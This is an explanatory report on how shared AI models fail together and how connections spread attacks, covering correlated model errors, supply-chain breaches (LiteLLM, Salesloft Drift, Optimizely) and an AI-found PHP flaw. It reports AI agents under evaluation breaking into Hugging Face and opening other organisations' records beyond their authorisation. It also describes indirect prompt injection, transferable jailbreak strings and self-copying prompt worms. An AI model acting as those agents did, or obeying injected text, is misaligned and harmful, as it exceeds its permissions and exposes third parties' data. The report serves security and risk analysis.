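In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the same specification to five coding agents, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial screening, and 27 of those never failed in a million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They should have calculated the smallest circle that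 contains three points, but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which two reliable programs can always outvote. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, because at least two of their members failed the same ones. The specification has also been public for decades, so some models' training data may have included it.

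*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have raised it to roughly 95%. Groups of programs from a single model achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. Using different models helped much more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

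These results matter for security because companies increasingly use AI to write software, defend it and search it for flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that this process relies on each stage catching what the others miss. If similar models do all three jobs, the model searching for flaws may overlook the mistakes that the model writing the software tends to make.

### What models have in common

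Developers train large language models, the AI systems that read and write text, on overlapping material from the internet. Some also train them on the output of other models. An error or gap in this training material can therefore affect many models at once. Companies often build products by adapting the same base model, and those products may keep its weaknesses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often models give the same wrong answer. On the first, which covered 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. On the second, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

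When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also agreed more often in their errors, even across companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both for diversity would have gained almost nothing on questions like these.

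The 60% on the smaller leaderboard and the 60% in the example of the two checkers measure different things. Kim and colleagues took the questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched, whereas the 60% in the example is the share of one checker's missed attacks that the other also missed. A checker that answers only "attack" or "no attack" can miss an attack in just one way, so two checkers that both miss it always give the same wrong answer. They would score 100% on Kim and colleagues' measure even if their mistakes were independent.

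In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

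Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They measured similarity with multiple-choice questions and acknowledge that they did not establish causation. Accuracy alone does not make models share mistakes. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases.

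### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Two models can fail the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raised this objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* to the studies by Kim and Goel, the first of which Nikhil Garg had co-written. Using the same two leaderboards, they compared the models with a baseline that allowed questions to vary in difficulty. Most of the excess agreement shrank, and some of it turned slightly negative.

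A further experiment made that result harder to interpret. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share a good deal of design and training, they found almost no excess agreement. It appeared once they added models from other companies. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, their shared errors look like the result of a hard question rather than a shared weakness. Jo and colleagues also proved that a rich enough set of hidden factors can explain any pattern of agreement, so the amount of excess agreement found depends partly on the choice of baseline.

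This dispute matters less than it seems to for someone who runs a checking system. Suppose one attack in ten is hard to spot, and each checker misses 77% of the hard attacks and 2.5% of the others. Their mistakes are unrelated within each group, so Jo and colleagues' method would find no monoculture. Each checker still misses 10% of all attacks, and 6% get past both. Knight and Leveson made the same point about their programs, that joint failures matter in operation whatever their cause.

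The best remedy depends on why both models fail. If they have the same weakness because of shared training, a model with different training could help. If the attacks are hard for any model, a third model would add little, and the bank would do better to collect other evidence, for example by phoning the customer.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 newer and older models on ten sets of questions. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Pairs still shared more wrong answers than this predicted, by an average of roughly 14% of the largest possible excess. This doesn't fully answer Jo and colleagues, because the baseline accounts for tempting answers but not for questions that more models get wrong. Tieman and Markou also used a file-compression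 program to compare the structure of the models' writing. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors, but the relationship was weak.

The evidence is clearer for copies of a single model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of such copies, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. A group of n forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4. In the experiment, a market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly, no better than one copy alone, which answered 70.2% correctly.

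### Attacks that work on more than one model

These averages understate the danger from an attacker, who can choose which attacks to send. If 6% of the possible variants get past both checkers, an attacker trying them at random needs about 17 attempts to find one, compared with about 100 if only 1% get past. The attacker can then reuse that variant against every organisation that has the same pair of checkers.

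Attackers can also develop an attack on their own copy of one model and then use it against another. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used small, freely available models to find strings of odd-looking text that made those models obey harmful requests. They then tried the strings on commercial models whose inner workings they could not see. The best combinations of strings worked on nearly nine in ten requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, about half of those to GPT-4 and about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Zou and colleagues suggested that the strings worked well on OpenAI's models because one of the free models was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

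Those rates are weak evidence about the models of 2026. But the gap between 2% and nearly 90% suggests that an attack's success on one model doesn't reliably predict its success on another, and that a well-chosen second model can be a real obstacle to attackers.

### A better algorithm that leads to worse decisions

Geer and colleagues feared that an unusual event, such as the release of a worm, would make a monoculture fail. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an algorithm can also do harm under normal conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

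In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy a ranking from a vendor that sells the same one to everybody. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available.

As an example, take three candidates worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. The staff put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time, with errors that follow a standard model of noisy rankings, the Mallows model. A firm's average hire is then worth:

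| | Other firm uses its staff | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its staff | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm gains by buying the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, but when both buy it, each ends up with 6.18 instead of 6.21. The firm that hires second then has to take the next name on a list that may already have ranked the first candidate too high. A separate ranking would have given that firm another chance to notice a good candidate.

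The theorem has two conditions. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on each list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though together they would do better if neither did.

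Real algorithms may not be that accurate. In the example, an algorithm that put the best candidate first 61% of the time would leave both firms better off. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there, but left open whether this holds in other models.

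Kim and colleagues tried a more realistic version with actual résumés and 20 language models. Firms made the worst hires when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when they used the latest models from different AI companies. These models made similar errors, but the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

If 20 firms each ranked job applicants at random and interviewed the top quarter, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the rejections were mistakes.

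Kleinberg and Raghavan's result applies to organisations that compete for the same people, borrowers or trades. Two water companies that use the same model to detect intruders do not compete in this way, so the share of attacks that gets past both is the better measure of the danger they face.

### What financial authorities fear

Banks and traders compete, but they also lend to and trade with one another. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system, warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. It compared this with the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 crisis. The committee also thought AI trading systems might take similar positions and then act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. In a 2024 survey by the Bank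 and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, the three most frequently named suppliers accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of outside model providers.

In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) warned that markets could become more volatile under stress if AI trading models all reacted to a shock in the same way. The Financial Stability Board warned in November 2024 that common models and data could make trading, lending and pricing move together. The IMF's May 2026 warning was more about shared platforms and cyberattacks. None of these warnings cites a market crash that shared AI models have already caused.

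There is some evidence against the fear that AI traders will follow the crowd. In a 2025 Federal Reserve paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models repeat a classic laboratory experiment on herding, in which traders can follow others or rely on their own information. The models herded less often than people had, but they did herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit in situations where following others was the best strategy.

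Herding in this sense means copying other traders, but models can move together without copying anyone. Funds that ignore one another will still sell at the same moment if their models respond to the same news in the same way. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), a design for investment management by AI agents, acknowledges this problem within a single fund. Its 21 agents each build a portfolio by a different method, but if they all run on one language model, their apparent variety could turn into "a single hidden bet". The paper recommends using several models and combining them with conventional software.

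### When the provider stops or changes the model

Products that rely on the same AI provider can also fail together when the model has made no mistake. On 11 December 2024, OpenAI installed a new monitoring program that overloaded the systems managing its servers. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use OpenAI's models were down or badly degraded for more than four hours. OpenAI had tested the program on a group of servers too small to reveal the problem. The overload also locked engineers out of the tools they needed to remove the program. Until they regained access, products that relied on OpenAI's models and had no fallback could not work properly.

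A fault that leaves the service running can last much longer. In August and September 2025, three faults in the software that runs Anthropic's models made some of their answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Anthropic took weeks to find and repair all three, partly because its routine tests did not detect the decline. An organisation that used Claude to check documents during those weeks would have had a masked fault, and so would others using the same service.

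A provider can also withdraw a model on purpose. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a programming tool, said Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. News reports at the time said Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was buying Windsurf. Windsurf turned to other suppliers of the same models and warned users that they might have trouble getting access.

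### How to measure it in working systems

Leaderboards test models on exam questions, but a bank needs to know how the whole system it has built around the model performs on fraud cases. The most useful test would send the same realistic cases to many organisations' working systems in the same week and record which cases each system got wrong. A regulator could then calculate how often one system misses the cases that another missed, separately for easy and hard cases.

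The cases would have to include planted attacks, because nobody has a list of the real attacks that every system missed. Statisticians often estimate the number of unseen cases from the overlap between two lists, but this method badly underestimates it when both lists tend to miss the same cases. In the example with 1,000 attacks, each checker catches 900, and 860 of these are caught by both. An analyst who assumed that the checkers were independent would estimate the total as 900 × 900/860, or about 942. Since the two checkers together caught 940, the analyst would conclude that about two attacks had escaped, when in fact 60 had.

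A test with 1,000 planted attacks would be enough to distinguish the two cases, because about ten would get past both independent checkers and about 60 past both related ones. But to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a million gets past both checkers, a tester would need about three million planted attacks with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when software has to be that reliable. A regulator would also need to repeat the test after every major update to a model.

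## How connections between AI systems give attackers more ways in

Links between organisations can let an attacker reach many of them even if they don't share a weakness. When a bank connects an AI agent to its mailbox, its customer records and a supplier's software, anyone who can email the bank, steal the supplier's access or alter the supplier's code gains some influence over the agent.

### Instructions hidden in ordinary text

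Well-designed software keeps commands apart from data. If a customer types a command into the name field of a web form, a properly written database program stores it as a name instead of running it. A language model, however, receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text, and has to infer from it what to do. Developers label the parts and train the model to follow instructions in only some of them, which usually works but is not guaranteed to.

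Users had already found that they could talk a model out of its instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an outsider can do this without direct access to the system, by leaving text where the model is likely to read it, such as on a web page or in an email. The model may then follow that text while working for somebody else. The paper called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on test applications and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could take instructions from hidden text on a web page. It also noted that the attack needs less technical skill than earlier attacks on machine learning, partly because the attacker may only have to state a goal and let the model work out the steps.

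The danger grows when the model is an agent, because an agent acts with its user's permissions. If the hypothetical bank's agent sorts complaints and can also read customer accounts and send email, hidden instructions in a complaint might make it send account details to a stranger. The bank's access controls would not block this, because the agent is allowed to read accounts and send email.

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own emails and files. An outsider could email an employee instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve that email along with confidential material and send some of the material to the outsider. The employee did not have to click on anything. The flaw depended on AI, because an ordinary mail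 program would have displayed the instructions without following them. Microsoft fixed the flaw for all customers at once, on its own servers, and said that none had been affected.

Developers have since made their models harder to redirect, but it is hard to say by how much. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. According to the papers that introduced them, most of these defences let almost no attacks through. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

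Anthropic's February 2026 tests of its model Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that the success of attacks depends heavily on the setting. None of the attacks worked when the model was writing software in a restricted environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Given 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. These figures come from the developer, which has since replaced the model, and newer models may do better.

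Even a very low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can send messages to many organisations. If an injection has an independent 1% chance of working on each agent and the attacker sends it to 500 agents, five will follow it on average, and the chance that none does is below 1%.

### One supplier's keys to many customers

A connector needs permission to enter the customer's systems. The customer usually grants this with a token, a string of characters that a computer accepts in place of a password. The token works even when nobody from the customer is present, until it expires or someone cancels it. A supplier with thousands of customers may therefore hold thousands of tokens. Anyone who steals them can enter each customer's systems and look like the supplier doing routine work.

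This happened in August 2025 to Salesloft, an American company that sells software to sales teams. Many customers had linked its AI chat tool, Drift, to their records in Salesforce, a widely used customer database. TechRadar's *Google security experts say Gainsight hacks may have left hundreds of companies* reports that criminals stole the tokens for these links, which gave them direct access to customers' Salesforce data. Google's analysts estimated that the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

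The thieves would have gained the same access from a conventional product that held the same tokens, because the breach did not depend on anything Drift's AI chatbot wrote or decided. AI contributed at most indirectly, because a company has to connect an AI tool to its records before the tool can do much with them.

The thieves also took data from Gainsight, which makes applications for Salesforce, and that theft led to a second breach in November 2025. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce installations, according to TechRadar. The criminals said their victims included LinkedIn and Verizon, but none of the companies that replied to reporters confirmed a breach. Salesforce cancelled every token for Gainsight's applications and temporarily removed the applications from its store. This was sensible, but it also cut off legitimate customers.

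### Attacks through a shared AI library

LiteLLM is a free library that makes it easier for an application to switch between AI providers. Researchers at the security firm Sonatype say it is an attractive target because it usually sits between an application and several providers, so it often has access to the keys for all of them (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, 2026).

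In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM by first compromising Trivy, a program that developers use to scan their own software for flaws. Trivy's maker, Aqua, had replaced its keys after an earlier attack but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time, and the group may have used one that still worked to steal the new ones. The compromised scanner then exposed a LiteLLM publishing key. On 24 March the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python software. These versions collected passwords and keys from the computers that installed them.

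PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts more than 119,000 downloads of these versions in the two hours and 32 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Programmers and their automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times over that period. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50% of installations were fetching whatever version was newest. The rest had "pinned" LiteLLM to a particular version, so they ignored newer ones. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites a lower count of 46,996 downloads, but over only 46 minutes. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because one automated system can download the same library many times a day.

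Some people installed LiteLLM only because another package they used required it. According to the count that Willison cites, 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not pin it in a way that would have avoided the malicious versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that people who ran LiteLLM from its official Docker image, a bundle containing the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the bundle used pinned versions.

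That protection failed seven months later. On 21 October 2026, attackers got LiteLLM's own release system to build, sign and publish a malicious version, as LiteLLM acknowledges. A digital signature normally assures users that software came from its maker, and this version did come from LiteLLM's release system. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the malicious version was on PyPI for 104 minutes and in the public Docker images for 154 minutes. Only customers using LiteLLM's private enterprise release were protected by design. By then, users were downloading the library about 23 million times a week. If the same share of users as in March fetched the newest version, they would have downloaded the malicious one from PyPI between 95,000 and 119,000 times.

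About four and a half hours after stealing the victims' data, the attacker was already testing cloud keys and checking whether they gave access to AI models, which a thief can run at the victim's expense. A company that learned of the attack the next morning would have been too late to cancel its keys before someone tried them. Automated intrusion tools could shorten the time between theft and use.

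It is less clear whether AI helped cause the October attack. According to Help Net Security, LiteLLM initially suspected that the attacker had found engineers' login tokens in its logs. The company had seen cases in which Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, included such a token in a reply, and a system that records replies would then store it. But LiteLLM later warned that parts of its early updates were inaccurate or incomplete, so the suspicion deserves little weight by itself. A bug the company reported in March shows that keys can reach logs without any mistake by a model. Some customers had added safety filters that returned the whole request they had checked, and LiteLLM logged it, including the customer's keys.

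Avoiding unnecessary connections can protect a system. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main store for JavaScript software, and of two on PyPI. One of the two PyPI packages was the official one for using models from Mistral, a French AI developer. LiteLLM could still offer Mistral's models safely because it contacted Mistral's service directly and had never installed the package.

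AI systems can also be the attackers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data that much of the AI industry shares. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part.

### Optimizely, a supplier with no AI in its product

Optimizely's website-testing tool lets a company show different versions of a page to different visitors and compare the results. The attack on it is relevant to AI connectors, even though the tool is not an AI component, because connector suppliers may also run code inside a customer's service and be able to change that code at any time.

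Optimizely's customers put a script from the company on their web pages. On 16 November 2026, an attacker used a flaw in the sign-up process to add malicious code to some of these scripts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware*. Visitors' browsers ran the code because it came from an address that the websites already trusted, so the attacker did not have to break into any customer's website. The code could copy card details that visitors typed into a site's own forms, replace cryptocurrency payment addresses with the attacker's, and try to take over iPhones and iPads with outdated software.

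The security firm Report URI found the malicious code on the sites of 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom. Infosecurity Magazine's *Optimizely Flaw Exploited to Serve Malicious Code* reports that it was in 188 of the 1,611 scripts the firm checked, or about 12%, and that nearly 19 hours passed between its first appearance and the last clean-up. Optimizely said that the attack affected fewer than 5% of its customers, according to Libnanews' *Optimizely*. The two percentages do not necessarily conflict, because Optimizely was counting customers and Report URI was checking the scripts it had been able to collect, which were not a random sample.

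Most of the affected organisations did not use a defence that was available to them. A website can give browsers a list of the addresses they may accept code from and send data to. Krebs on Security's *Attackers Used Optimizely to A/B Test Malware on Top Websites* (2026) reports that 68 of the affected sites had no such list and another 50 had one that permitted both the malicious code and the theft. Only 24 sites, or 15% of those Report URI reviewed, blocked the attack completely. A strict list is a nuisance to maintain because a marketing department has to get a new tool's address approved before using it.

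The effect also depended on what the link connected to. The owner of Vodafone's Australian business said its affected pages handled no payments or passwords and that it had found no evidence of stolen customer data, according to iTnews' *Hijacked website testing tool plants card skimmer on Australian brands’ sites*. The article also mentions a 2018 attack that put cryptocurrency-mining code on more than 4,000 sites through Browsealoud, a tool that reads web pages aloud, so attackers were using this route well before companies began widely connecting language models to other systems. Scott Helme of Report URI told Krebs on Security that AI has made the malicious scripts easy to write, but he was speaking about attackers in general.

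### When an attack can spread by itself

The Optimizely attack reached many organisations, but it did not spread from one victim to another, because visitors' browsers did not infect other websites. An attack on AI agents could in principle spread further if every agent that follows the hidden instructions also passes them on. Greshake and colleagues raised this possibility in 2023, with the example of an email assistant that reads a malicious message and then sends it to other people's assistants.

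Epidemiologists describe this kind of spread with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases each case causes while nearly everyone is still unaffected. It is the equivalent of r for failures that cause further failures. If an affected agent reaches eight others, and each is affected with probability 0.2, the reproduction number is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 and the attack tends to grow. If the probability is 0.1, the reproduction number is 0.8 and the attack dies out after affecting an average of five agents, including the first.

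| Agents that each one reaches | Chance that each is affected | Reproduction number | New cases expected in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 110 |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 6 |

The bottom row matters most for a company that is still adding connections. The agents in that row resist the attack as well as those in the row above, but each one reaches twelve others instead of eight. That difference alone makes the attack grow instead of dying out, and no test of a single agent would reveal it.

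A number above 1 does not make an epidemic certain. At 1.6, there is about a 17% chance that the attack affects none of the first agent's eight contacts, and about a 30% chance that it dies out early, either at the first step or soon after. Otherwise, it eventually reaches about 64% of agents in a large population where agents choose their contacts at random and nobody intervenes.

The same arithmetic gives another reason to use more than one model. Suppose half the agents run a model that the attack affects with probability 0.2, and the other half run one that is immune to it. An affected agent then reaches only four vulnerable agents on average, and the reproduction number falls from 1.6 to 0.8. The attack dies out, which protects even those who use the vulnerable model. This works only if the two kinds of agent are well mixed. If each company's agents all run the same model and communicate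 mostly with one another, the reproduction number inside a company that uses the vulnerable model is still close to 1.6.

The average number of further cases per victim can also hide the risk from a single supplier with access to many companies. The Drift theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. One of them, Gainsight, held keys to many other companies, which let the attack spread to more than 200 others. If no other victim passed the attack on, each victim caused about 0.3 further cases on average, far below 1.

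### Self-spreading prompts in the laboratory

Several research groups have built prompts that copy themselves. Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi built an email assistant for *Here Comes the AI Worm* (2024) and tested it with models from OpenAI and Google. A malicious message could make the assistant include the same text in its replies, which passed it to the next assistant. Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari simulated groups of up to 50 agents in *Prompt Infection* (2024). The malicious prompt spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it ran out of unaffected agents, much as a disease would.

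The largest simulation, *Agent Smith* (2024) by Xiangming Gu and colleagues, had up to a million agents that talked in random pairs and could show each other pictures from memory. The researchers put one specially altered image into one agent's memory, and within about 30 rounds nearly all the agents would produce harmful output. They also calculated that the image would die out if agents recovered from it fast enough relative to how fast they passed it on.

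These experiments establish that a prompt can copy itself from one model to another, but they don't reliably show how far one would spread among working systems. The million agents all ran the same small model, constantly exchanged messages with unfamiliar agents and stored what they were shown, and nobody monitored them for attacks. Real agents mostly work for one organisation, with different models, instructions and permissions, and many never send anything to another agent. The models in all three studies are also at least two years old. Newer models are harder to redirect, but companies also give them more connections and more freedom to act. The reproduction number depends on how easily models are redirected, multiplied by how much they can connect and act.

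Self-spreading attacks on the software around AI are already a practical problem, and they can work without manipulating a model. PyPI describes a cycle in which malicious code steals publishing keys from a programmer's computer, attackers use the keys to add the code to that programmer's packages, and people who install those packages have their own keys stolen. Help Net Security reports that after the Trivy attack, TeamPCP is also thought to have released a program that automated this cycle on npm. Here too, a reproduction number above 1 means the attack grows. Pinning package versions lowers that number by making each user less likely to install the bad version, and faster reporting lowers it by shortening the time in which anyone can install it.

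### What incident data would have to show

All these cases show that connections let one attack reach many organisations. They do not establish that connected organisations lose more overall, because a supplier also prevents some attacks that its customers would have suffered without it.

The number of organisations reached is a poor measure of loss. According to Krebs on Security, the Optimizely attacker is known to have taken about $7,500 in cryptocurrency, or $42 for each of the 178 organisations, plus an unknown number of payment cards. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover hit one carmaker and cost £1.9 billion. Help Net Security cites an analysis that linked the files stolen from LiteLLM's users in March to 2,488 corporate domains, but a company whose key is in the files may have cancelled it before anyone used it. A useful record would give each victim's financial losses, including the cost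 of investigating and replacing keys, even where the thieves took nothing.

It would also need a fair comparison. Large companies tend to have more connections than small ones, but they also have more to steal and better security staff, so comparing the two groups would mix up all three effects. The LiteLLM attacks are closer to an experiment. Among companies that always fetched the newest version, luck largely determined whether an automated system ran during the two and a half hours when the malicious version was available or shortly before. If researchers followed both groups for a year, the difference in losses would be a reasonable estimate of the losses caused by one compromised link. To judge whether the link was worth having, they would still need to know how often companies without it suffered attacks that the supplier would have stopped.

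A long list of victims may contain little statistical information about how often suppliers fail and how severe those failures are. The 178 organisations in the Optimizely case count as one event because one flaw at one supplier exposed them all. Similarly, a database with 2,000 victims of ten supplier attacks is closer to ten observations than to 2,000.

Investigators would also have to record how the attacker got in and where the attack went next. The Los Angeles Times reported that in October 2026 hackers took control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires. Those losses are much stronger evidence about the risks of connected systems if the hackers reached all the refrigerators through one shared service than if they broke into each shop separately. For AI agents, investigators should also record the agent's permissions and how many other systems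 it reached, so that researchers could estimate a reproduction number from real incidents.

A register that relied on victims to report incidents would miss those the victims hadn't noticed. India's national cyber response team, CERT-In, has described cases in which AI agents under evaluation went beyond their authorisation and opened other organisations' business records, including personal information. According to Business Standard, none of those organisations had noticed, and they found out only because the AI providers disclosed it.

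## Whether AI-assisted bug finding favours defenders

A patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw and build an attack on it. Anyone who has not installed the patch is then in more danger than before its release. AI can speed up the work of both sides, so whether it favours defenders depends on which steps it speeds up most.

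Suppose half of the machines that still need a patch receive it every h days, and attackers need t days to build a working attack. The share of machines still exposed when the attack is ready is 0.5^(t/h):

| Time attackers need | Half install every 7 days | Half install every 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 1% | 33% |
| 5 days | 61% | 88% |
| 1 day | 91% | 98% |

When many people use the same software, these percentages amount to very large numbers of machines. If 98% of users are exposed, that means 490 machines for a program with 500 users and 49 million for one with 50 million.

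Attackers now take hours or days to add a publicly demonstrated flaw to their toolkits, down from one or two months, says Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, in UA.News' *OpenAI model helped identify a vulnerability in PHP*.

### An old flaw in PHP

PHP is a free programming language that runs on web servers. About 69.7% of websites whose server language analysts can identify use it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns in its guide *PHP2Shell* (2026) that PHP also runs inside firewalls, phone systems and other products whose owners may not know it is there. Yet the PHP Foundation, which pays for much of its maintenance, has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026).

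PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in how PHP manages memory. In one, a program that runs out of memory can leave data half-written, and PHP's clean-up code then treats the data as complete. In the other, PHP can keep using data after releasing the memory that held it. Either flaw can let an attacker run commands on a server without logging in, according to the PHP project's *News Archive* (2026). Every PHP version from the past decade has at least one of the flaws, so the mistakes predate AI programming tools.

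People had also noticed the first problem before AI found it. The security firm Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024, but a limited budget made it concentrate on the most critical parts, according to The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing the problems the audit found, a PHP developer noticed signs of the memory flaw. Nobody had a working attack, every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs, and the work stalled. PHP's developers now call the delay an organisational failure, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026).

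On 30 July 2026, another security firm, Calif, began a new audit using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. It reported a working attack on 11 August, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, reported a different route on 24 August. It had found the problem by accident when a researcher asked an AI agent whether a weakness in one web program also affected another. After eight hours, the agent reported that it did not, but that something was wrong in PHP itself. The researcher at first assumed the model had made a mistake, and his team needed several days to understand and reproduce the problem, according to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*.

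The researchers who found the flaws disagree about how much credit the AI deserves. Wiz says one researcher did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months (Qazinform's *AI uncovers critical flaws in software powering much of the web*). Calif says knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model, as Constantin reports. Both accounts fit the record. People had seen the weakness two years earlier, but only researchers with AI tools turned it into an attack.

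### The leak and the first attacks

PHP's developers and their partners then had to write a repair, test it and keep it secret. They managed this for about ten weeks. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* sets out the final hours from the PHP Foundation's account and the company's own traffic records, which supply most of this timeline (in UTC):

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records the first known attempt |
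| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' catalogue numbers start circulating online |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes patched copies too early |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patch |
| By 26 October | Researchers confirm successful attacks on decoy servers |

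PHP had planned the release for 22 October but brought it forward by a day because of the leak, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The PHP Foundation criticised Chainguard for giving attackers a patched version to study before most users could install one. That risk was real, but the scanning had started almost four hours earlier, so Chainguard cannot have caused it. The senders of about a third of the scanning traffic labelled it as defensive.

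The attempt of 17 October is harder to interpret. Amazon found it by searching old records after the patch came out, and could not say whether it would have worked on a real website or how the attacker knew about the flaw. Better secrecy might have prevented the attempt if someone had leaked the flaw, but if the attacker had found it independently, the defenders' lead was about to end anyway.

An undisclosed bug is harder to keep secret when more organisations know about it. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the bug stays secret 67% of the time with 40 organisations, but only 13% of the time with 200. But early warning is useful. Cloudflare switched on protection for its customers about nine hours before the bug was announced, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI has since proposed telling organisations in stages and giving each only the details it needs (Help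 Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026)).

### Many exposed servers, few known break-ins

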